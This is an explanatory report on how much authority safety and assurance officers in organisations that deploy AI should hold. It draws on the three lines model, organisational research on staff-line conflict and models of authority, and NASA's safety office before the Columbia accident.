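# Safety and assurance officers in organisations that deploy AI: advisory or command authority

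## What are staff authority and line authority?

Line authority is the right to make decisions and give orders within the chain of command that runs an organisation's main work. Staff authority is the right to advise the people who make those decisions, but not to give them orders. A ward manager has line authority over the nurses on a hospital ward. The hospital's lawyer has staff authority, and can explain to the same nurses what the law requires but cannot assign their shifts. An organisation that deploys AI usually gives someone the job of checking that its systems are safe and meet its standards. It then has to decide how much authority that person has when the operational head disagrees. The operational head is whoever answers for the operation that uses the AI, such as a commander in armed forces or a manager elsewhere.

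The terms "staff" and "line" come from armies. Until the later 18th century, most commanders handled intelligence, supply and planning themselves, with informal help from subordinates. Austria was among the first states to give commanders a permanent staff. Archduke Charles of Austria already set out the modern division in regulations he wrote in 1805. The commander decides what should happen, and the chief of staff works out the details for everyone below.

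Functional authority lies between staff and line authority. It is a specialist's right to give binding instructions on one subject to people outside the specialist's own chain of command. For example, a hospital's finance department has functional authority if it sets the rules for expense claims, and the head of surgery must follow those rules even if they outrank every accountant.

### Safety officers and assurance officers

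A safety officer looks for the ways a system can cause harm and tries to reduce them. An assurance officer gathers and judges the evidence that a system meets its standards. The two can reach different conclusions about the same system, since it may pass every test in a standard that omits a hazard, or fail a test that has little to do with harm. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, define assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective.

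A safety officer who uses power to redesign a dangerous system is doing the job well, but an assurance officer who does the same ends up judging her own work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, therefore wants internal auditors to decline to give assurance on any activity they are, or recently were, responsible for.

Many organisations have not decided who does either job. Spink and Davis (2025), in *Designing AI Governance Structures*, cite an Australian index in which 77% of organisations rated themselves capable of building responsible AI systems, but only 25% had clearly designated roles for AI responsibility. When an existing department takes on the work, it is most often privacy or legal and compliance (22% each in an international survey they cite), then IT (17%). They see a possible conflict of interest in choosing IT, because the team that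 installs the AI would also oversee it.

### What makes a post strong or weak

People who argue about whether such an officer is "independent" or "has teeth" are often talking about different things, because at least five features of the post can vary separately.

- **Powers:** what the officer may do about somebody else's decision.
- **Reporting line:** the link to the superior who sets the officer's tasks, appraisal, pay and promotion. A dotted line is a secondary link that carries information or professional guidance but no control of career or budget.
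- **Budget:** whether the officer can pay for her own tests, and who can cut the money.
- **Access to information:** whether she sees the system's logs or only a slide about the logs.
- **Security of tenure:** who can remove her and on what grounds, which for some posts the law restricts.

Under the IIA's model of internal audit, the audit chief reports primarily to the board, which hires and fires the chief, approves and funds the audit plan, and gives the chief free access, including private sessions without management. It would be hard to make four of the five features much stronger. Yet internal audit has no decision-making authority, as Mims (2026) points out in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, so an internal auditor can report to the board that a system is dangerous but cannot switch it off.

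An officer may also hold a formal veto but have little power in practice, because the operational head sets her bonus or because she never hears of the launches she could have vetoed. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) reports a criticism from research on banks that the people who oversee risk may not realise they see only what the people running the business choose to show them. The best-known example of an office weak on several of these features is NASA's safety office before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

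### The powers in rising order

In this invented case, a hospital has bought an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. The head of medicine, who is the operational head, wants the tool live on Monday. The hospital's standard allows 1% faulty summaries. The safety officer has checked 500 drafts and found 15 faulty, which is 3%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of that size would contain 15 or more faulty drafts only about once in 5,000 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nobody disputes her figure, so what happens on Monday depends on what authority the hospital has given her.

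| Power | What it lets the officer do | Monday at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Give an opinion, which the operational head may ignore or never ask for | The tool goes live if the head of medicine still wants it |
| To be consulted by right | Insist on a hearing before the operational head decides | He hears the 3% figure, and may then launch anyway |
| To concur | Withhold an agreement that the decision needs alongside the operational head's | No launch; the two of them take the dispute to the chief executive |
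| To approve or refuse | Make the decision herself | She refuses, and the tool stays off |
| To stop a running system | Halt a system in use without first asking the operational head | If the tool goes live at eight, she can switch it off at five past |
| To grant or refuse waivers | Decide whether a system may run although it misses a requirement | She can hold the hospital to 1%, or let the tool run at 3% on written conditions |

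A right to be consulted gives her no more power to stop the tool from going live than advice would, but it ensures that the head of medicine hears her concerns first. If the hospital discharges 200 patients a week, 3% means about six faulty letters, where the standard allows two. If one of the six leaves out a blood thinner and a patient has a stroke, he cannot claim that nobody told him.

The larger change comes with concurrence, the rule that a decision needs the specialist's agreement as well as the operational head's. With weaker forms of authority, a launch goes ahead even if the two disagree, whereas concurrence stops it unless somebody acts. The person in a hurry to launch then has to do the persuading. Concurrence is probably the most useful place to draw the boundary between an advisory post and one with more authority.

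If a safety officer objects to a tool that the head of medicine wants to launch, both concurrence and approval stop the launch, but they settle the dispute differently. Under concurrence, neither of the two can launch the tool alone, so their common superior has to decide. Under approval, the officer's refusal is already a decision, and the head of medicine must either get the tool repaired or appeal while the refusal stands. Approval also shifts some of the blame to the officer. If she approves a tool that later harms a patient, she will have to explain her own signature as well as his.

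All of these powers apply before launch. Suppose the tool had passed its tests at 0.8%, went live, and climbed to 3% in its third week after the vendor updated the underlying model. An officer with only the power to approve has already used it, so she must persuade the head of medicine to halt the tool. With stop authority (the power to halt a system already in use without first asking the operational head), she can switch it off and argue the case afterwards. But doctors then go back to writing the letters by hand, and some patients wait longer for a bed or for the journey home.

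Waivers come last because they affect the standard itself. A waiver is formal permission to proceed even though a requirement is not met. If the safety officer can refuse any tool above 1% but the head of medicine can grant waivers, he can waive the limit and leave her with no grounds to refuse. If she controls the waivers, she might allow 3% for thirty days on a single ward, with a doctor reading every draft before it leaves the hospital. A waiver differs from risk acceptance, which is a named person's formal decision to proceed with a known remaining risk and answer for it. The hospital could sensibly require her to sign the waiver and him to sign the risk acceptance.

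The order is rough, because a hospital could give its officer stop authority but no say over launches, or the other way round. Even an officer with every power in the table does not command the medical department. She can keep this tool off the wards, but she cannot order the doctors to use a different one or move two of them to proofreading. She has functional authority over one subject, which is usually what people mean by giving safety officers "command authority".

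Organisations also combine advisory and command authority. Spink and Davis report that at the drug company AstraZeneca, an AI Resolution Board reviews and approves high-risk uses, while a Responsible AI Consultancy Service gives teams ethical guidance. They also describe large organisations where business units approve their own low-risk tools and send high-risk ones to a central body. An officer in such an organisation may be able to veto the discharge tool but only advise on a tool that books meeting rooms.

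### The three lines model

Many companies, especially banks, divide this work using the three lines model, in which a "line" is a layer of risk work. This use of "line" is unrelated to line authority, and most people in the model's second and third lines hold staff authority.

The first line consists of the people who run an activity and manage its risks. The second line supplies expertise and monitors and challenges the first line's work. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. In the hospital, the head of medicine would be in the first line, and the safety officer would be in the second in most versions of her job. Schuett traces the first explicit mentions of the model to about 2003 and its popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation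 followed it.

The IIA called the model "three lines of defense" in 2013, dropped "defense" from the name in 2020, and issued a new version on July 8, 2026, which its *Statements of Position* page lists as current. Two points in the 2020 text matter for a safety officer. The lines are roles rather than positions on an organisation chart, so one person can hold both a first-line and a second-line role. The second line is never fully independent of management, whoever its members report to, because its support and challenge are part of how management decides.

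The 2026 wording is even looser about who belongs in the second line. In his 2026 commentary *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Marks quotes it as giving second-line roles "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". He prefers this to older language about overseeing the first line because he thinks a risk manager's job is to help managers decide well. But he also thinks that finance, information security and many production supervisors now fit the definition. The quoted phrase leaves open whether a second-line officer may refuse anything.

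Schuett was among the first to work out how the model would apply to companies that develop and deploy AI, such as DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. In his version, research leads and product managers form the first line. Ultimate responsibility for that line rests with one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer, and he advises against splitting it between several. The second line is a risk management team under a chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The third line is internal audit, which reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Most big technology companies already had internal auditors, but they tended to neglect the harm AI might do to society. Most research labs had none and would need to appoint at least one person.

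He writes that a legal and compliance team belongs to the second line only if it has no decision power and merely supports the first line. If it is responsible for ensuring compliance, it can be part of the first. By the same test, the hospital's safety officer would change lines on the day she gained the power to refuse a launch, even if her desk, boss and work stayed the same. The IIA's model is less strict because it lets roles blend, and a second-line officer with a veto does not obviously break it. Calling an officer second-line therefore does not establish what she has the power to do.

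The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) builds on Schuett's proposal but suggests that the second line report to the board or its risk committee, and that only the first line report to the chief executive. It also allows technical safety teams in the second line, which Schuett had argued against in general, partly because such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management.

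It is unclear whether any of this makes organisations safer. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, in a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions. Critics of the model argue that second-line staff are often too close to the people who earn the money, lack the expertise to challenge them, and add a layer that lets everyone assume somebody else is in charge. Schuett treats these criticisms as reasons to design the lines carefully, and acknowledges that his own argument for the model rests on plausibility.

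AI developers have been slow to adopt the model, at least in what they publish. In 2022 Schuett found no sign that any big technology company or AI research lab had adopted it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The scores cover only published policies, so a company may employ an auditor without mentioning it in its policy.

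## Why do safety officers and the people in command clash?

Conflict between advisers and managers predates AI, and most of the research on it comes from factories, laboratories and banks. That research still explains a good deal about safety officers, because an officer without command authority is in the same position as any other specialist in a staff post.

Safety officers and the people in command clash partly because of how organisations divide the work. Acquisition Talk's *Staffs set up a hierarchy within a hierarchy* (2019), a post on a blog about defence procurement, quotes an argument that the roles of advisory staff and managers overlap, since nobody can carry out a plan without using some discretion. Staff also have to justify their existence, because the organisation has no reason to keep them if managers never take their advice. But if the boss does take it, the staff are making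 the judgments while he holds the legal authority, and the managers below him feel undermined. The hospital's safety officer has the same problem. She looks unnecessary if she finds nothing wrong for a year, but anything she does find makes work for the head of medicine.

### Dalton's factories

The best-known study of the problem is *Conflicts Between Staff and Line Managerial Officers*, which the American sociologist Melville Dalton published in 1950. He drew on three plants in related industries, each with 4,500 to 20,000 employees and 200 to nearly 1,000 managers. He had either worked among those managers or knew people who did, so he heard things he would not have learned from a questionnaire. However, his findings also depend heavily on one observer's judgment.

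The staff officers were chemists, accountants, personnel officers and engineers. Dalton found that they were not always content to advise, and that line managers did not always welcome their help, as in theory they should have. The staff officers were younger than the line managers and had more formal education. Between 1944 and 1950, staff turnover was two to four times that of the line. Many staff officers had arrived from college expecting a sound argument to win. Older line managers disliked taking what felt like lessons from people so much younger.

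Dalton attributed the conflict to the staff officers' conspicuous ambition, their anxiety to prove they were useful, and line managers' control over their careers, since nobody kept a senior staff post without the line managers' approval. That control should worry a safety officer most, because a specialist who embarrassed a production manager could later need that manager's approval for a promotion. Some specialists looked for another job. Others learned which ideas the powerful managers would welcome, and overlooked broken rules to stay on good terms with them.

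This kind of accommodation could extend to the reports a plant sent to its central office. *Managing the Managers* (Dalton, 1955) describes a corporation's central office imposing a new control on one plant's managers while informal groups worked to evade or modify it. Dalton's 1959 book *Men Who Manage* describes feuding plant managers who began to cooperate against pressure from above. The stock lists they sent to the central office came to match, or nearly match, the results of the supposedly surprise inventories. The reports the office received were not entirely accurate but were good enough to plan with. The auditing staff at a plant the book calls Milo, whose work included inventory control, answered directly to the central office, so a separate reporting line evidently did not guarantee accurate reports.

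The line managers also had some reason to be suspicious. Staff officers at Milo were unofficially expected to help senior executives learn about irregularities in production, so a foreman who thought the visiting engineer was reporting back to those executives might well have been right. A safety officer for an AI system has the same difficulty, because she needs the people who run the system to tell her about its near misses, cases that almost caused harm.

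Later researchers disagreed about how serious and how general this conflict was. In 1966 *The Authority-Influence Role of the Functional Specialist in Management* still described the evidence on people outside a direct chain of command as scarce. Belasco and Alutto concluded in 1969 that conflict between staff and line might be milder than people had assumed, and different in nature. According to *Line & HR Conflict* (2012), they found only moderate disagreement, and only over how much more say people wanted in future decisions. A 1965 study of an industrial research laboratory looked for seven expected sources of strain between scientists and managers and found two. This roughly fits Dalton's account, because the scientists and managers there had similar backgrounds and clearly separate roles.

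Potts (1985) reviewed 44 documents that compared line and staff managers and identified 21 differences that could affect how they behave. Overall, the structure seemed to favour line managers over staff managers. But Potts only counted differences that other writers had reported, and offered the conclusions as hypotheses for later research on universities.

Better manners would probably not end the conflict. *Organizational Conflict* (Pondy, 1967) treats fights between staff and line as bargaining between interest groups over scarce resources, like wage negotiations and budgeting. It is also not obvious that an organisation should want to end the conflict. *Project Management* (1973) called for re-examining the presumption that conflict between managers and professionals does damage. The managers in *Men Who Manage* got on better once they had agreed on what to tell head office, but head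 office knew less as a result. If a safety officer never clashes with anyone, the systems may be fine, or she may have stopped reporting what she finds.

### Who really decides when the officer has a veto

Dalton's specialists mostly lacked the power to refuse anything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why a veto may not solve this problem. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A person can have formal authority without real authority if somebody else knows much more about the choice.

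In their model, a principal holds formal authority over an agent who proposes projects. Here the principal is a safety officer with a veto, and the agent is the team that wants to release the hospital's discharge tool and its later updates. The fit is loose, since the principal in the model can pick any project, whereas a veto holder can only refuse. Both sides investigate. The officer learns enough to judge a release for herself with probability E, and the team does so with probability e. If she is informed, she decides. If only the team is informed, she accepts its recommendation, so the team in effect decides in (1 − E)e of cases. If neither is informed, the team admits it and nothing goes live.

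| Officer informed (E) | Team informed (e) | Officer decides | Team in effect decides | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 60% | 28% | 12% |

In the first row, the officer can veto any release, yet the team decides 72% of them. Tripling her chance of being informed cuts the team's share to 36%. Her formal powers are the same in both rows. Only how much she knows has changed, and that depends on things like her budget, her access to logs and the number of tools she has to cover.

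The last row allows for the team's reaction. Investigating takes effort, and a team that expects the officer to overrule it has less reason to bother. In the model, the team works up to the point where the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is what it gains from getting its own way. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 halves that reward, from 0.8b to 0.4b. If e then falls to 0.7 (an invented figure, since the true fall depends on how burdensome the effort is), cases in which nobody knows whether the release is safe become more common than when the officer hardly checked.

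This discouraging effect arises in work where nobody knows beforehand which choice is bad. Where both sides know what counts as wrong, as with tax evasion, Aghion and Tirole accept the usual view that more checking makes people behave better. An assurance officer who tests a tool against a fixed 1% limit is more like a tax inspector. A safety officer looking for hazards that no standard lists needs the team to look for them too, so discouraging the team would do more harm.

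The 72% depends on the assumption that an uninformed officer says yes. She does so in the model because the team's favourite project is, on average, at least somewhat good for her, while refusing it gets her nothing. That is a strong assumption about safety, where the release a team wants may be the one that hurts somebody. If she refused by default instead, with E at 0.2, she would block 80% of releases, including the 72% that the team would otherwise decide, unless the team brought her evidence she could check.

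Aghion and Tirole describe something close to this in a footnote. If a possible project would leave the principal worse off than doing nothing, and the agent's information is verifiable, she can withhold approval until the agent shows that its proposal is not that project. So refusing by default works well when good evidence exists and is easy to check. If the team can offer only assurances, she has to block most of its proposals or start giving in.

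How long a safety officer can hold out also depends on the people above her. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) argues that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. On that view, the safety officer has a veto only as long as the chief executive allows it, and he may withdraw it if she blocks four releases in five.

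Aghion and Tirole also work out what makes a principal more likely to approve a proposal without checking it. She checks less when she has many subordinates or trusts the agent. She also checks less when the decision is urgent, because investigating delays the product. They raise the possibility, without working it through, that an agent might submit a project late to get it past a principal who would dislike it. If so, she should check the latest submissions most closely. A Friday afternoon request for a Monday launch would then deserve extra time from the safety officer, but its urgency makes it likely to get less.

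A veto can also reduce what the team tells the officer. Suppose the team knows something early on that would make her investigation easier, such as which wards produce the strangest summaries. Let β be the share of its benefit that the team would keep if her preferred option won. In the model, the team gains from telling her only if β is greater than e. With e at 0.9, her option would have to leave the team with more than 90% of its benefit. If it would leave the team with only half (β = 0.5), the team does better to keep quiet, much as Dalton's managers did with head office. If the team had kept the final decision and the officer had only advised, the team would have had nothing to lose by telling her.

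This is a serious but limited argument for an advisory post. Aghion and Tirole doubt that an agent with formal authority would always want to share information when money is involved, and they find that a principal's authority can encourage communication when the two sides want similar things. An adviser who hears everything may also be unable to do much about it. Aghion and Tirole's model is theoretical, and they admit that real authority is hard to measure. Even counting vetoes can mislead, because a team that expects a refusal may never ask for approval.

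### What pay does to independence

Unlike the agent in the basic version of that model, traders respond to money. In *Financial Risk Management*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009) ask when an independent risk manager with the power to refuse a trade fails to restrain them. A trader chooses between two assets with the same average value, one riskier than the other. She shares in the gains but not in the losses, so she leans towards the riskier one. News then arrives about which asset will pay off. Her choice needs the risk manager's approval, which he gives if his expected reward from the trade exceeds the cost of the capital it ties up.

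Suppose the news favours the less risky asset and is right 70% of the time. With no risk manager, the trader compares a 0.7 chance of the smaller bonus with a 0.3 chance of the larger one, and follows the news as long as the larger bonus is less than about 2.3 times the smaller. Now suppose she needs approval from a risk manager who earns the same whichever asset succeeds, and whose likelihood of approving is proportional to the asset's chance of success. Because he may refuse the asset or it may fail, she weighs 0.7 × 0.7 against 0.3 × 0.3, and follows the news until the larger bonus is about 5.4 times the smaller. Beyond that, she proposes the riskier asset whatever the news.

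If the risk manager earns twice as much when the risky asset pays off, the limit drops from 5.4 to 2.7, which is hardly better than having no risk manager. He can still refuse, but he has less reason to. Riskier assets have a similar effect even when his pay is flat, because the trader stands to win more from them.

Landier and colleagues also argue that a trader with a lot to gain can offer the risk manager a favour in return for approval, such as a future job on the trading side. The offer is more likely to work as the gap between their possible rewards grows. They cite the French bank Société Générale, which lost $7.7 billion in 2008 through the trader Jérôme Kerviel. The bank's internal inquiry mentioned collusion by an employee in the middle office, which processes and checks trades. A safety office can also depend for its budget on the people it checks, as NASA's did when the shuttle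 programme paid for the office's safety work.

Their remedy is to make proposals that go against the evidence more expensive to approve. In the model, a large enough surcharge always gets the trader to follow the evidence again, although it works poorly when the evidence is weak or the market underprices risk. UBS, the Swiss bank that lost billions on American mortgages, did not use one. By its own account, it passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting for how they used it.

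The paper offers a model and a few anecdotes from banks, so it cannot show how often any of this happens. But the same incentives can arise outside banking. An AI company that promoted engineers for launches and filled its product teams with former safety reviewers would give both groups reasons to let a doubtful release through.

### The operational head's case

Managers also have a good case, although most of this research is easy to read as a story of managers refusing to listen. The oldest part of their case is unity of command, the principle that each person should take orders from only one superior, which the French mining engineer Henri Fayol set out in 1916. Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, lists clear lines of authority and a clear separation of staff and line among the marks of what he calls the mechanical school. The human relations school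 that opposed it cared more about people and accommodation.

But the practical problem remained after the school went out of fashion. If the head of medicine tells a nurse to use the discharge tool and the safety officer tells her to leave it alone, she has to guess whose instruction to follow. After an accident, the head of medicine and the safety officer can each blame the other. *Readings in Global Organization Design* describes this as a classic fault, in which people do not know how much authority and responsibility they have and senior production staff complain of undue interference from specialists. The cause is usually the structure rather than the personalities.

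The operational head can also argue that advisers do not bear the consequences of delay. Suppose the discharge tool saves a doctor 15 minutes a letter. At 200 letters a week, doctors spend an extra 50 hours a week without it, and none of that time comes out of the safety officer's budget. Suppose also that doctors working by hand get 5% of their letters wrong, which is ten faulty letters a week, against six from the tool. An officer who refuses the tool because it misses the 1% standard is following the rules correctly, but more patients go home with a faulty letter. People are more likely to blame her for the tool's mistakes if she approves it than for the doctors' mistakes if she refuses it.

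Hindsight is also unfair to the person in command. Stulz (2022), in *Risk Management Failures*, separates flawed assessments by risk managers from corporate decisions that lost money but were reasonable when executives made them. Anyone who runs an operation long enough will have accidents that follow reasonable decisions, and those accidents do not show that a safety officer should have had a veto.

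A similar argument to the one about delay applies to operational heads, who may get the credit for a launch and move to another job before the harm appears. A trader who shares in gains but not losses is an extreme case. Officers see the harm a launch could do more clearly than the harm caused by delay, while operational heads do the opposite. If doctors do perform worse than the tool, it is probably better to change the 1% standard openly than to have the officer enforce a number nobody believes in.

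Unity of command is also a stronger objection to stop authority than to concurrence. Under concurrence, the nurses still take orders only from the head of medicine. But an officer who uses stop authority to switch the tool off at five past eight changes the ward's work for the day without going through the head of medicine, who is still responsible for the patients waiting for a bed.

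## What did the Columbia accident show about a safety office without power?

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven crew. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broken a hole in the left wing, which let in superheated air during re-entry. NASA, the US space agency, had safety staff at headquarters, at its field centres and in the meetings where managers discussed the foam during the flight, but they had almost no influence on the managers' decisions. A public inquiry examined their jobs, budgets and meetings in detail, which makes this the best-documented case of a safety staff that could not restrain a programme.

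### The safety office after Challenger

NASA had tried to fix this problem before. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission led by William Rogers titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". No system safety engineer (a specialist in the hazards of a whole system rather than of single parts) had joined the teleconference with the booster rockets' manufacturer the night before the launch. The commission wanted a new headquarters office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and be independent of the programmes.

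NASA set up its safety office in July 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the office's head never got direct authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on programmes and centres for money.

Outside reviewers repeatedly pointed out that NASA's safety offices lacked independence. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the field centres' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. It wanted central funding, which NASA never introduced. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety function one of "three keys" to each launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the others. This report calls that arrangement concurrence. The board that investigated the accident thought the idea imperfect, but agreed that an independent safety function should be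 able to halt flight preparations or intervene after launch.

The Kraft report of 1995 had given NASA the opposite advice. It described the shuttle as about as safe as the technology allowed, recommended cutting back the safety organisation, and dismissed people who raised concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy".

### Responsibility without authority

By 2003 the headquarters office handled safety policy, advice, coordination and budgets, while the programmes decided how to carry out the work. The shuttle programme manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety and had a safety staff of one. For anything more, the programme bought services from the safety organisation at a field centre, so the amount of checking depended on what the manager wanted and could afford. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld report in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*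 that at times a single system safety engineer supported an entire centre.

The safety office had what Aghion and Tirole would call formal authority without real authority. It signed the certificate of flight readiness before a launch, which on paper looks like concurrence, but its staff could do little detailed analysis of their own. The board described them as having to choose between rubber-stamping the programme's work and arguing in a meeting where the other side almost always knew more.

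One division chief at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He also ran the safety review that briefed headquarters before each launch, so he was expected to assess his own activities independently. The shuttle programme did not officially recognise that review.

### What the safety staff did during the flight

Launch videos showed that foam had hit Columbia in a way nobody had seen before. A group of engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but programme managers refused. The team then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board thought this was backwards, because the people who want to continue a dangerous operation should have to prove that it is safe.

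The team estimated the damage with Crater, a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for. Safety staff did not question the use of the model. The team briefed engineers for 40 minutes, but mission managers heard a three-minute version. Safety staff belonged to the team, the engineering group it briefed and the management team above both, but the investigation board described them as "present but passive" because they said very little in any of the three.

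The evidence does not quite show that a veto would have saved the crew. NASA told the board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", so in theory everyone already had stop authority. But members of the Debris Assessment Team told the board they feared ridicule from peers and managers if they raised contrary views. A safety officer who has no analysis of her own, and hears from every manager that foam is a maintenance issue, may not want to use a veto. The board blamed the safety staff's silence on a lack of capability and resources independent of the programme, and more authority without those might have changed little.

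### More than 3,000 waivers

The shuttle programme also controlled the exceptions to its own requirements. NASA tracked 5,396 hazards on a list of critical items. Of these, 4,222 were in the most serious category, in which a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. The board found that 3,233 of those, or 77%, had waivers, which allowed the shuttle to fly despite a potentially fatal weakness. More than 36% of the waivers, over 1,100, had gone ten years without review. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld give the number of waivers as 3,222, but they draw on the board's report, so the difference is probably a copying error.

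NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a critical part. Some parts, such as a shuttle's wings, cannot have a backup, so a large number of waivers does not prove carelessness. But the board doubted that anyone could manage so many, and the people granting them also had a launch schedule to keep.

Foam shedding was among the waived hazards. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld point out that NASA had not ignored it. Foam had been coming off for 20 years, and engineers had tried several fixes, all of which failed. They warn that it is much easier to see the foam as critical after the accident than before. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science, disagreed. At a hearing published as the committee's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), he said that this was "not even close" to a case visible only in hindsight. Both views may be right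 about different moments, since foam was one of thousands of listed hazards before the flight, but asking for a photograph did not take much foresight once a large piece had hit the wing.

### How the programme took over the review panel

The safety staff had once had a stronger check on the shuttle. In 1981 NASA created the Senior Safety Review Panel to examine data on new hazards and the technical reasons for declaring a hazard closed. The safety organisation was responsible for the panel, and its chair and members came from safety offices. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how that changed:

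1. The shuttle programme asked for some of its own people to support the panel as advisers.
2. After a few years, programme representatives sat on the panel as members.
3. Those representatives began to take leading roles.
4. By 2000 the programme office was responsible for the panel, and its representatives outnumbered the safety engineers. A member of the programme office had replaced the Johnson Space Center's safety manager as chair, which broke a NASA-wide rule for such boards.
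5. Somebody proposed taking away the safety engineers' votes. An uproar stopped that.

The panel's remit also shrank to "out-of-family" problems, those outside previous experience. Foam strikes counted as "in-family" because NASA had seen them before and believed it understood them. Each flight that survived a foam strike therefore gave the panel less reason to review the next strike.

The early steps were reasonable. Programme engineers knew the shuttle better than most safety staff did, and a panel that never heard from them would have made worse decisions. The safety officer in the invented hospital would probably be glad to have a ward doctor at her review meetings. But if the head of medicine's deputy chairs those meetings and his colleagues hold most of the votes, her right to withhold agreement has very little effect, even though nobody decided to abolish it.

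Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld also explain that nobody notices the danger in time because cuts to safety work seldom cause an accident straight away. The cuts look harmless, so managers under pressure make more. When a safety team prevents accidents, people may even conclude that they never needed it. In *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (2005), Leveson, Barrett and colleagues write that NASA's safety reforms after Challenger eroded in this way. They expected that structural changes alone might lower risk for a while but would very likely be undone if people's values and the pressures on them stayed the same.

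### Independent of the project manager but not of the engineers

Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld set out three principles for placing system safety staff in an organisation:

- They need a direct link to the people who make decisions, and enough standing to influence them.
- They need independence from project management, but not from engineering.
- They need direct channels of communication to most parts of the organisation.

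Safety staff should be independent of project managers but work closely with engineers. A project manager has to worry about cost and schedule, so safety staff who depend on him for money will find it hard to tell him to wait. Engineers choose the design and know how it works, so safety staff who are cut off from them hear about a design only after it is settled. NASA instead made its safety staff depend on the projects for money and put them in the quality assurance organisation, a low-prestige group away from the design engineers. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld saw signs of "cosmetic system safety", in which people keep immaculate hazard logs that justify decisions the project has already made.

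NASA did badly on the other principles too. Most centres had only a dotted line between system safety and the projects, and such a structure can look reassuring on paper after it has lost its influence. Information became scarcer in the 1990s, when NASA handed much of the shuttle's safety work to a contractor and moved from "oversight" to "insight", or following the work through reviews and metrics. It also cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half.

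Under these principles, the hospital's safety officer would work alongside the people who configure the discharge tool and have access to its logs and early drafts, and someone other than the head of medicine would set her budget. The advice suits a safety officer better than an assurance officer, who would end up judging her own work.

### The board's remedy

The board's main organisational recommendation was to move control of technical requirements from the shuttle programme to an independent technical engineering authority. The authority would set the standards for the shuttle, be the only body able to waive them, own the hazard reports, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so the programme could no longer avoid a review of foam loss by calling it familiar. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would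 have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and "direct line authority" over the shuttle's entire safety organisation. The office would have commanded the safety staff, while the programme manager would still have run the programme. But he could no longer have bought as little safety work as he liked or waived a requirement himself.

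Much of this came from the US Navy. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies submarines against flooding. Its project managers cannot adjust a requirement without approval from both the organisation that owns the requirement and the one that verifies compliance. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which also separates technical authority from project management, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

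The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. Launches in that programme failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The board chose organisations already known for good safety records and did not look for any that had an independent authority but a bad record. The Navy programmes also had intensive training, stable budgets and a habit of inviting dissent, any of which might explain their results. Military and commercial launches also differ in ways other than who checks them.

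### What NASA made of it

The board required only a detailed plan for the reorganisation before shuttles flew again, plus annual reports to Congress. NASA accepted the diagnosis. Its own follow-up review, *Organizational Structure*, treated the lack of authority and independence as a problem for the whole agency, but agreeing on how to reorganise was harder.

Bryan O'Connor, a former shuttle commander, was NASA's safety chief when he wrote *Some Safety Lessons Learned*. He says NASA asked an outside group, the Covey-Stafford team, to judge its changes against the "intent" of the board's recommendations. The team consulted board members, but the team, those members and NASA's leaders could not agree on what the intent had been. This led to several false starts, uneven changes and misunderstandings that still persisted when he wrote.

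O'Connor also thought the organisational findings had little evidence behind them. The final report included seven volumes of factual information, all of it, he says, about the technical failure. Yet the board was so prominent that NASA found it very hard to modify the board's recommendations, let alone disagree with them. O'Connor's complaint is specific, though he was hardly neutral, since he headed the office that the board had criticised.

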